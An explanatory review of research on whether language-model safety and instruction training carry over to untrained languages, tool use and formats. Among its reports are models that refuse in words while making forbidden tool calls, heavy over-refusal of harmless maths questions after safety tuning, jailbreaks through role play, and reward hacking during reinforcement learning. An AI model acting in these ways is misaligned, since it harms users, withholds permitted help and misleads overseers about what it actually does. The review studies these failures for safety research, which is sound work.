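# Evidence that safety training can generalize far beyond its training data

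## What it means for safety training to generalize

Safety training is meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests, avoid toxic text, and act honestly and within its authority. Developers train the model on a limited set of examples, mostly in English and mostly chats. People then use the model in dozens of languages, and increasingly as an agent that runs code, sends messages or moves money on a user's behalf. Safety training generalizes to the extent that good behavior carries over to situations the examples did not cover. Researchers call such situations out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data in language, topic, format or task.

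Many studies document safety training failing to generalize. Fewer have found that it does, sometimes to languages or tasks absent from the training data. Those findings matter in practice because nobody can write safety examples for every language and every tool. They also bear on the harder question of whether a model can learn something like a general value, or only a large collection of habits tied to particular situations.

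### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about languages and the world, but it mainly continues whatever text it receives. It has no settled habit of answering questions or declining some of them. It learns those habits in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining.

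Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or another model. A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal.

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, and preference tuning makes use of this. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model that can score any response. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that this takes more work than SFT because it requires training a second model and generating many rounds of answers.

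Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the notation of *Value Drifts* (2025), it treats the following quantity as the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The constant β controls how tightly training holds the model to that copy, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Training then pushes the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. The difference between the two methods matters for generalization because a separate reward model can succeed or fail in a new language, and so can the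 model that learns from its scores.

Safety examples are a small part of this training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the published recipe for Olmo 3, an open model whose supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used 2.1 million examples. Two of the safety datasets, with 10,957 and 49,373 examples, together make up less than 3 percent of that total. Most of the other examples teach skills such as conversation, mathematics and following precise instructions.

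"Safety" also covers several behaviors, and training may generalize for one but not for another. Refusal studies send a model harmful requests and report the harmful-response rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer (some papers call this the attack success rate). Toxicity studies typically give the model the opening of a text and score the continuation for insults or hate, so there may be no request to refuse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists honesty among the aims of preference tuning, along with helpfulness and harmlessness. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) noted that training against toxicity and bias seemed to transfer well between languages while refusal training did not, and left the reason as an open question.

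Restraint in using tools differs from the other safe behaviors. Whether deleting a record is harmful, for example, depends on whether the user asked for it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safe action therefore depends on what authority the user granted, and that training cannot instill it because the text the model sees does not contain this information. That conclusion looks too strong, since instructions often state what an agent may access or change. But the distinction between harmful requests and unauthorized actions holds up, and it is a reason to doubt that training a model to refuse bad requests also teaches it to stay within its permissions.

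### Why broad transfer was not to be expected

Suppose every harmful request in the training data is in English and gets a refusal. The rules "refuse to help with serious harm" and "refuse English sentences containing certain words" both fit these examples equally well, so the training set cannot favor either.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on data like the training data. Those predictors may behave quite differently on other data. The standard test on held-out examples from the same source does not reveal these differences, because all of the predictors pass it.

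There is direct evidence that models learn partly the wrong rule from safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused about 4 percent of these harmless rewrites. After safety fine-tuning it refused 71 percent, even though the training mix also contained harmless requests with helpful answers. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to be increasingly far from the original wording, the refusal rate fell to 45 percent, which shows that the model was refusing partly because of phrasing.

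Still, underspecification leaves open which rule the model learns, so it won't necessarily learn the narrow one. The broad rule may be easier to learn than a list of English words if the model already represents "harm" in many languages from pretraining. In an early hint of this, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, followed instructions in languages that its post-training barely covered. Such results would be less surprising if, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, post-training mainly selects a style of response and adds little knowledge.

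In practice, safety training has often failed to generalize. Yong and colleagues, who reviewed nearly 300 publications, cite many studies in which models were less safe outside English. The gap tends to be widest in low-resource languages, those with little text in the model's training data. Recent models vary a lot. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models in up to 60 languages and found that the harmful-response rate of Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 0 percent in English to an average of 13.7 percent in other languages, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at about half a percent in both. Safety training can also fail in unusual formats and unfamiliar tasks. In five models tested by Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had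 tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that one model refused 58 percent of harmful requests in a chat format but only 3 percent of the same requests in an agent format. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused in writing while taking the forbidden action.

### How researchers measure transfer

The basic measure divides the improvement on the untrained language or task by the improvement on the trained one. A value of 1 means full transfer, 0 means none, and a negative value means the untrained case got worse. Improvement in a language that did not appear in the training step under test counts as zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

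The numbers in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Harmful-response rate (invented numbers) | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% |
| After safety training in English | 10% | 35% |
| After equal training on ordinary English chat | 35% | 45% |

English improved by 30 points and Swahili by 15, so the simple ratio is 15/30, or 0.5. The last row shows the comparison model, which had the same amount of training with no safety content. It also improved by 5 points in each language, perhaps because any chat training makes a model behave more like an assistant. Subtracting those 5 points leaves gains of 25 in English and 10 in Swahili, which lowers the ratio to 0.4. Without the comparison model, we would wrongly attribute all of the improvement to the safety examples.

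The amount of training has to match for the same reason. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adding Russian versions of the math training problems to the English ones raised average accuracy over eleven languages from 54.2 to 57.9 percent. But this also doubled the amount of data. When the researchers doubled the English data instead, accuracy reached 55.8 percent, so more than a third of the apparent benefit of Russian came from training on more problems.

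How well safety training appears to generalize can depend heavily on which ratio is used to measure it. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on English refusals only. Its harmful-response rate fell from 74.7 to 0.9 percent in English and from 26.2 to 1.7 percent in German. Dividing the German improvement by the English one gives a transfer score of 0.33, but German started so low that the highest possible score was 0.35. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by first dividing each improvement by its own starting level, which gives German a score of 0.95. A third measure, used for reasoning tasks in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), compares transfer with the gain from training directly in the target language. Direct German training lowered the harmful-response rate to 1.2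 percent, so English training achieved 98 percent of the improvement that German training did.

Any of these ratios can mislead on its own. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a base model showed much higher relative transfer than an instruction-tuned one (1.95 against 1.23) but finished with slightly lower accuracy because it had started much lower. After the English-only training, the share of German questions answered in German fell by nearly 40 percent, so some of the safe answers were presumably refusals in the wrong language.

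A model can also achieve a low harmful-response rate by refusing nearly everything. In one of Xue and colleagues' runs, safety fine-tuning reduced harmful answers to between 0 and 1.4 percent on three benchmarks, but the model then refused about 96 percent of grade-school mathematics questions. Any claim of transfer therefore needs a check for over-refusal, preferably in the same languages and with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. On one test set of such pairs, built by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both gave harmful answers to 0.4 percent of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused 32 percent of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen refused 3.5 percent. Even this check is rough, since human raters agreed that a supposedly harmless request was harmless only 65 percent of the time.

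A model can also look safe because it lacks ability. Command R 7B made unsafe tool calls on 11 percent of harmful requests, the lowest rate in Gupta and colleagues' study, but those were the only harmful requests on which it used a tool at all. The same problem arises in languages that a model barely understands, so comprehension, or how well a model understands an input in a given language or format, needs to be measured separately.

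### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests of released models show how safe the systems people use are, often across many languages, but they show little about why. Yang and colleagues note that such models differ in starting point, data, training method and family all at once. Developers also disclose little about their training. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and testing in several of those languages for only 5. So when a released model behaves well in Thai, an outsider usually cannot tell whether English safety training carried over or whether the developer did safety training in Thai.

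The best evidence that particular examples caused an improvement elsewhere comes from experiments in which researchers train the same starting model on different data and keep everything else fixed. These experiments differ from training in practice because they tend to use smaller open models and a few thousand examples. The choice of starting model can also make the results misleading. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with Llama models whose refusal behavior other people had removed, so English training may have partly revived multilingual safety that the original developer had trained in, rather than taught it afresh.

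Some researchers examine model internals to test whether the same mechanism produces refusals both in settings that safety training covered and in new ones. A common method is to compute a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the direction found with English prompts influenced refusal in all four languages tested, while those found with Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no measurable effect in any. This is consistent with a shared mechanism that some languages activate only weakly. But a shared signal may be only part of what causes refusal. Gupta and colleagues found that a weak refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five of their models. Restoring the signal to the level seen in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent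 of those calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

Theory can say under what conditions transfer should happen. The simplest argument uses gradients, the directions in which a small change to a model's weights raises its error fastest. Let L_E be the error on English safety examples and L_S the error on Swahili ones. A training step of size η on the English examples changes the Swahili error by approximately

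ΔL_S ≈ −η (∇L_E · ∇L_S)

so Swahili improves only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to internal pathways shared by high-resource and other languages, and concludes that overlap between pathways does not guarantee transfer. The shared part must also do safety work in the weaker language, and the training must push it in a helpful direction. The approximation holds only for small steps, though, and real training takes many.

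*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) studies transfer to unfamiliar framings of a request. In its simplified model, training on trick questions protects against a new framing to the extent that the training questions already varied in the ways the new framing does. Where that overlap is small, the result doesn't guarantee transfer, though transfer may still happen.

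## Instruction following in languages that training barely covered

OpenAI made InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that a language classifier labeled about 96 percent of the roughly 110,000 instructions in their dataset as English. They thought the true share might be 99 percent or higher, because the classifier made mistakes. The rest were in at least 20 languages, including French, German and Swahili. The finished model could still follow instructions in other languages.

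Ouyang and colleagues published an example in which the prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas in French, as if it were continuing a list of writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the behavior, but they did not pick out the best answer. The prompt explicitly asked for a story in French, so the example doesn't show which language the model would use by default. The researchers noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. They did not measure how often it did this or how often it followed instructions in other languages. Still, they took its ability to follow such instructions as a sign that it had generalized the notion of "following instructions".

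### Does the result need a special explanation?

Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, said that nobody knew why this worked. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he recalled asking in German for a summary and getting a good one in English. The model evidently understood German, he said, but it could have treated a German request as unfamiliar and done something else. He wanted to know what mechanism in the model made the behavior carry over.

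Some people argued that there was little to explain because following instructions is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept simple and useful enough that most learners would arrive at it. On this view, the language of an instruction matters about as little as the color of a car matters to someone who has learned to drive.

As with refusals, though, other rules also fit the training data. One is "follow instructions and answer in English", which InstructGPT often seemed to do. Another is "follow instructions in English, and otherwise continue the text", which would have left GPT-3's behavior in French unchanged. The argument also predicts generalization that didn't happen. "Refuse to help with crimes" looks like an equally natural concept, but Leike pointed out in the same interview that ChatGPT would help with crimes it normally refused to assist when users framed the request as role play.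 Unless we can tell in advance which concepts will be natural for a model, the argument mostly explains successes after the fact.

A second reply was that a model already competent in German needs no special explanation for following German instructions. This is partly right, since Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting, so fine-tuning did not have to teach it French or German. But GPT-3 was presumably able to write some kind of frog story, and it produced more prompts instead. The model's existing knowledge of French doesn't explain why English training changed what it did by default in French.

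One objection to both replies is that English training would not help if someone wrote the frog request in a code the model had never seen. Transfer between encodings is therefore not automatic, and the success with German still needs an explanation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model cannot read an unknown code, but GPT-3 had read plenty of German. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) lists German as 1.2 percent of GPT-3's pretraining documents and French as 1.0 percent. The more informative cases are languages that a model can read but in which the trained behavior does not appear.

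Another possible explanation for the transfer was that models use the same internal parts to process meaning in every language, and that fine-tuning mostly changes those parts. This was a guess when people proposed it for InstructGPT.

### Forty examples can make a difference

InstructGPT was not a clean test of zero-shot transfer. If 1 to 4 percent of its instructions were not in English, it trained on roughly 1,100 to 4,400 non-English instructions, and far fewer can improve a model's answers in other languages. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model trained on text in hundreds of languages, on 4,640 instructions with responses. When they replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in 11 other languages, the model's answers in those languages improved substantially. In another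 run, they spread a similar number of examples over only five other languages, and answers also improved in six languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

Shaham and colleagues also fine-tuned 12 models on one language each. For each language, such as Czech, an AI judge compared the other models' answers with those of the model trained on that language. A score of 50 percent meant that the two models were equally good, and 0 meant that the model trained on another language lost every time. English transferred best on average and Hindi worst, but the Hindi model still scored above 30 percent in 9 of the 11 other languages. Unlike InstructGPT, all 12 models consistently answered in the language of the instruction. The researchers suspected that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining was the reason.

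### Doing the task, in the right language, and correctly

Kew and colleagues tested models pretrained mostly on English. English made up about 90 percent of the documents in Llama 2's pretraining data, and German made up 0.17 percent. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of these with conversations in a second language, 200 more with a third, and so on. Adding the second language significantly raised helpfulness scores in high- and medium-resource languages, including ones not in the fine-tuning data. The gains leveled off at about three languages. They concluded that two or three languages are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of transfer.

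The helpfulness scores, however, reflect both the quality of the answers and whether they were in the right language, because any answer in the wrong language automatically got the lowest mark. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is just a letter, training on extra languages brought no consistent gain. So the second language probably taught the model mainly to reply in the user's language, and much less about how to do the task.

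The claim that a second language is necessary was also too strong. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, fine-tuned a larger Llama 2 model on English instructions only and had fluent speakers rate its answers to 30 requests. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 2, first for English, then for French, Portuguese and Russian together.

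| Fine-tuning data | Helpfulness | Right language | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 English examples | 1.77 / 1.35 | 2.00 / 1.87 | 1.80 / 1.46 |
| 1,000 English examples | 1.60 / 0.94 | 2.00 / 1.27 | 1.83 / 1.16 |
| 15,000 English examples plus translations into the three languages | 1.79 / 1.09 | 1.93 / 1.96 | 1.79 / 1.24 |

With 15,000 English examples, the model rarely answered in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina note that this contradicts *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which recommended fine-tuning on several languages at once. But with only 1,000 English examples, wrong-language answers became common, although the English ratings fell much less. Raising the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, to ten times the best value also made the model overfit to English. This may partly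 explain the disagreement with Kew and colleagues, who trained many times over on a fairly small set of conversations.

These runs also count against the argument from competence. The base model was equally competent in French in both rows, but the English training transferred much better in one than in the other. So competence in the language isn't sufficient for transfer, though it may be necessary.

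The model explained the rules of games popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages. Adding translated examples made wrong-language answers rarer but did not improve accuracy. Starting from a base model with more multilingual pretraining did not improve accuracy either. The test used only 30 requests, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but we see no sign that fine-tuning let the model use in French everything it knew in English.

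In low-resource languages, a model may answer in the right language but still fail at the task. Llama 2's answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic looked convincing at first and passed an automatic language check, but Kew and colleagues read them and found they were mostly nonsense.

### Newer models

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Studies from 2025 and 2026, which used more languages and better controls, largely confirm that the ability to do a task carries over across languages. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran 220 fine-tuning experiments on Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 base models, using math problems and API calls (structured commands to other software). Fine-tuning in almost any single language improved performance in all the languages they tested.

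Adding a second language to the English data helped further. In languages absent from the training data, median accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for API calls and 1.6 points for math. When models were tested in the second language itself, the gains were 9.3 and 8.4 points. Doubling the number of examples may explain part of the gains, even though the added examples were only translations of the same problems and Dhaliwal and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving.

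Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. In *GRPO Beyond English*, researchers rewarded nine models for correct answers to automatically generated reasoning problems. English-only training raised accuracy on German problems by 22.9 points, which was 87 percent of the 26.4-point gain from training in German. It raised accuracy on Swahili problems by 17.3 points, only 54 percent of the 32.2-point gain from training in Swahili. On types of problem absent from training, English and German training each raised accuracy in German by 8.7 points.

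The models could solve German problems without reasoning in German. The researchers also rewarded reasoning in English, and models trained on a single language with this reward reasoned in English about 90 percent of the time, even when the problem was in a language absent from training. A score for correct answers therefore doesn't measure whether a model can write in German.

Transfer to new languages also occurs in models that aren't chatbots. In *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025), models that judge statements instead of generating text were fine-tuned on 11 languages. They averaged 59.4 in those languages and 58.2 in others. The small gap suggests that their ability to handle new languages came mostly from multilingual pretraining.

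Some newer models still had trouble answering in the right language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) linked unwanted switches into English to fine-tuning that relied too heavily on English. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B still switched often, but a version fine-tuned on multilingual instructions almost never did. As with the older models, training seems to fix the problem fairly easily.

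English-only training can also make a model worse in other languages. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on English tasks about hate speech. Training on all the English data lowered its classification scores in other languages below those of the original model, while training on only 1,000 examples from each dataset produced some positive transfer. More English data had helped Chirkova and Nikoulina's model, so the effect doesn't depend on quantity alone. Their 15,000 examples covered many kinds of request, which may have made it harder for the model to overfit.

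Developers who want good performance in many languages still have reason to train on them. In six of nine cases in *Multi-SFT* (2026), models fine-tuned on the multilingual dataset had a higher multilingual average than the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers. But the training data differed in more than language, so the multilingual examples may not explain the whole advantage.

### Why helpfulness is weak evidence about safety

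Nearly all of these studies measured helpfulness or accuracy. OpenAI told the contractors labeling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model complied with most requests, including harmful ones, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse for later work. A tendency to comply therefore carried over to French, and that tendency also makes a model more useful to someone making harmful requests in French.

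Chirkova and Nikoulina rated harmlessness, and their main model scored 1.98 out of 2 outside English, almost the same as in English. But their prompts were ordinary requests, such as to write an email or give advice, so the model had few opportunities to cause harm.

The results make it more plausible that refusals could transfer, because they show that English fine-tuning can change a model's default behavior in languages that the training barely covered. Refusing is in some ways easier than helping, since a refusal needs no facts about the topic, and one in the wrong language still withholds the harmful answer. But the model has to recognize the harm in the new language and decline even though its instruction training pushes it to comply. If compliance carries over to Swahili better than refusal does, training in English could make a model more dangerous in Swahili.

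## Reward models and preference tuning trained in one language

Most of the comparisons developers have collected for preference tuning are in English. The training can carry over to other languages in two ways. A reward model trained on English comparisons may score Spanish answers sensibly, in which case developers can use it to train a model in Spanish. Or a language model tuned only on English comparisons may give better answers in Spanish.

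### How a reward model can score a new language

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They change its output from a prediction of the next word to a single number r(x, y), which scores response y to prompt x. They then train it on pairs in which a person preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyze paired comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability of that preference:

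P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, it is 73 percent, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95 percent. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

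Nothing in the formula depends on language. The reward model processes a Spanish answer with the same weights as an English one, so if pretraining led it to represent an answer and its translation similarly, their scores should be similar too. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, note that this requires a model that understands both languages, and answers that are about as good in translation as in the original. They expected the second condition to fail for some tasks that depend on local culture.

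There are two common ways to use the scores. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, so the model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change the model. It maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from, and π and β have the same meaning as in DPO.

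### Swapping reward models between languages

Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with about 7,700 to 14,000 ratings per language. For open-ended dialog, they trained reward models on preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used each reward model to improve a language model in each of the languages. Supervised fine-tuning in the target language meant the language model could already do the task in that language, so only the preferences came from the reward model's language.

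Human raters compared the improved answers with those of the fine-tuned model, in English and Spanish only. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

| Task and method | English answers: English reward model | English answers: other reward models | Spanish answers: Spanish reward model | Spanish answers: other reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 60.9% | 51.9–62.6% | 69.0% | 61.2–67.4% |
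| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.7–66.2% | 62.7% | 60.6–65.9% |
| Dialog, best-of-n | 67.6% | 71.4% | 56.4% | 52.0% |

The abstract reports that people preferred the cross-lingually trained models more than 70 percent of the time in the best case, which was the Spanish reward model applied to English dialog. The English reward model reached only 52.0 percent on Spanish dialog. Raters judged just 100 pairs for each best-of-n combination, so the margin of error is about 10 points and the 52.0 percent may not be an improvement. The summaries are better evidence, because the win rate was above 50 percent in all 20 cross-language combinations.

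With the large version of PaLM 2 as the judge, best-of-n summaries had an average win rate of 58.8 percent across all 30 cross-language pairs. The four pairs that fell below 50 percent all applied Russian or Vietnamese reward models to German or English. Similarity between languages didn't predict which pairs would work. With reinforcement learning, for example, the Vietnamese reward model improved English summaries more than any other did.

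### Why a foreign reward model sometimes worked better

When an AI judge compared best-of-n summaries, the English reward model beat the target-language reward model in all five other languages. For Russian summaries, its win rate was 70.7 percent, against 63.6 percent for the Russian reward model. In human ratings, 8 of the 10 reward models trained in a different language did better than the target-language one after reinforcement learning, but only 3 of 10 did with best-of-n. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

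Wu and colleagues suggest that a native reward model, one trained in the same language the model writes in, is easier to exploit. If Spanish ratings happen to favor summaries containing certain Spanish words, a reward model trained on them will reward those words, and a model writing in Spanish can raise its score by using them more often. An English reward model may similarly favor certain English words, but a model writing in Spanish rarely uses those words and so can't exploit the preference.

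They offer some evidence for this. When they machine-translated the ratings into the target language and trained a reward model on the translations, the average win rate was 57.5 percent, slightly below the 58.8 percent from using the foreign reward model directly. A reward model trained on the translations learns from the same preferences, but it can also learn to associate them with particular words in the target language. They also tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65 percent of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63 percent when it scored another. Both gaps are small, and translation errors could explain the first. The English reward model also had more training ratings than any other, although the amount of data did not predict how the reward models ranked overall.

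It is also unclear how much the reward models had learned about quality. In dialog, a simple rule based on answer length sometimes matched human preferences better than the reward models did. The reward models agreed with that rule on 72.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 56.6 percent expected from their accuracy alone. A preference for longer answers would carry over easily to Spanish.

### English data against translated data

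Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, ran a more controlled comparison. They combined 86,000 English preference pairs, some about safety, and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, so each reward model learned from the same content. The table shows how often the reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the better of two answers on a benchmark the researchers also translated. The first number in each cell is for the reward model trained in the test language, and the second is for the one trained in English.

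| Test language | All categories | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 88.0 / 89.3 | 79.1 / 86.3 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 88.5 / 88.7 | 75.4 / 83.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 80.9 / 84.3 | 69.6 / 69.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 81.2 / 82.6 | 68.7 / 54.7 |

English training gave higher overall accuracy in every language. Safety accuracy was also higher, by 0.2 to 4.5 points, in all eight comparisons across Llama and a second model, Qwen 2.5 3B. The clear exception was Chinese chat, where accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower with English training and the Llama version scored close to chance.

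The biggest gain was on Chinese reasoning questions, where accuracy was 52.6 percent with Chinese training and 79.3 percent with English training. This category includes computer code and mathematics, which machine translation can easily damage. English training may therefore have done better because its data was original rather than translated, not because of the language itself. Either explanation favors training directly on English data if a developer has only English preferences, since the alternative is to translate them.

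Hong and colleagues attribute the result to how much the training disturbed the underlying model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how far its internal representations had collapsed into one another. Training in English kept the representations closest to those of the original model, and training in Korean collapsed them the most. This fits the accuracy scores, but it is only a correlation across a few reward models.

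The English reward model was also useful for training. Hong and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 prompts in each language. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers, then trained Qwen on these pairs with DPO. With the English reward model, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points. Reward models trained in the target language did no better in any of the four languages.

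### Newer reward models

Reward models can transfer to other languages and still work less well in them. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested a range of reward models in 23 languages and found significantly lower accuracy outside English, especially in languages with fewer resources. The gap has since narrowed in some models. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Nemotron 49B, a large reward model from Nvidia. The version trained on English preferences scored 88.3 percent on M-RewardBench, and the one trained on 13 languages scored 89.0 percent. The multilingual version was also 0.9 points better in English, so its advantage may come from having nearly twice as much data. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, outperformed the original M-RewardBench baselines across the same languages.

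Anugraha and colleagues also tested how well models judge whether a text is toxic, averaged over 27 languages. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B as a judge on English data alone raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 78.4 to 87.1. Fine-tuning on 72 languages raised it to 90.0. But for Qwen3 14B, English data added 1 point and multilingual data added almost 12. The comparison is uneven because the multilingual set was far larger and included safety examples in many languages, while the English-only 14B judge had 4,000 examples. Still, the 8B result shows that a model can learn much of this skill from English.

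Training on English preferences can also hurt performance in other languages. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to assess whether answers in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. When they trained it only on English examples, it did worse across the varieties than it had before any training. Wu and colleagues expected transfer to fail in cases like this, since an English example contains no information about which expressions sound natural in Bengali.

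Some reward models also favor English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) translated the same answers into ten languages and checked whether their scores stayed the same. Stronger reward models were more consistent, but two of those tested were biased toward English. Training a language model against such a reward model could encourage it to answer in the wrong language.

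Translating answers into English before scoring them seems to be a poor solution to these problems. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used a model tuned on English preferences as the reward model, with scores calculated from the DPO formula. When this model scored answers in their original language, the resulting training improved performance in most languages. When the researchers translated the answers into English first, performance fell in every language except English.

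### Tuning the language model on English preferences

In all of these experiments, the language model was tuned in the target language, and only the reward model was trained in a different one. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference tuning in English improves a model's answers in languages absent from that tuning. The researchers started with Aya-23-8B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference tuning. They compared DPO with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model.

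Both training sets contained 50,000 prompts. An AI judge compared the tuned models with the original Aya on 200 prompts per language and could declare a tie. The English-only RLOO model won 46.3 percent of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost about 39 percent, so it beat the original overall. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points.

| Tuning data | DPO: English | DPO: untrained languages | RLOO: English | RLOO: untrained languages |
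|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages | 22.0 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 19.4 |

With English-only data, DPO's gain in untrained languages is about 0.1 times its gain in English, while RLOO's is about 0.8 times. These ratios are rough because each English margin comes from 200 prompts, but the difference between the methods is large. Dang and colleagues think RLOO generalizes better because the model keeps learning from its own new answers, while DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs.

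Splitting the same number of prompts among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, instead of using only English, more than doubled RLOO's margin in the 18 languages still left out of training. It also improved English, despite using only a fifth as many English prompts. English preferences therefore transfer to other languages, but training on a mix of languages works better. When the researchers increased the data to 230,000 prompts across all 23 languages, the RLOO model began to get much worse partway through training. They suspected that it had found ways to get high scores for bad answers, perhaps in languages that the reward model handled poorly.

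Aya was built to support its 23 languages. In less well-supported languages, even preference pairs in the target language may not help. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) found that DPO on such pairs improved answers in high- and medium-resource languages but could make them worse in low-resource ones.

### Political opinions

A model can give clearer or more useful answers without any change in its attitudes. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) studied attitudes directly, using six of 15 multilingual models that answered political questions consistently when the wording changed. These six expressed mostly left-leaning opinions, with few differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. A model could have one set of opinions for all its languages, or separate sets that happen to agree.

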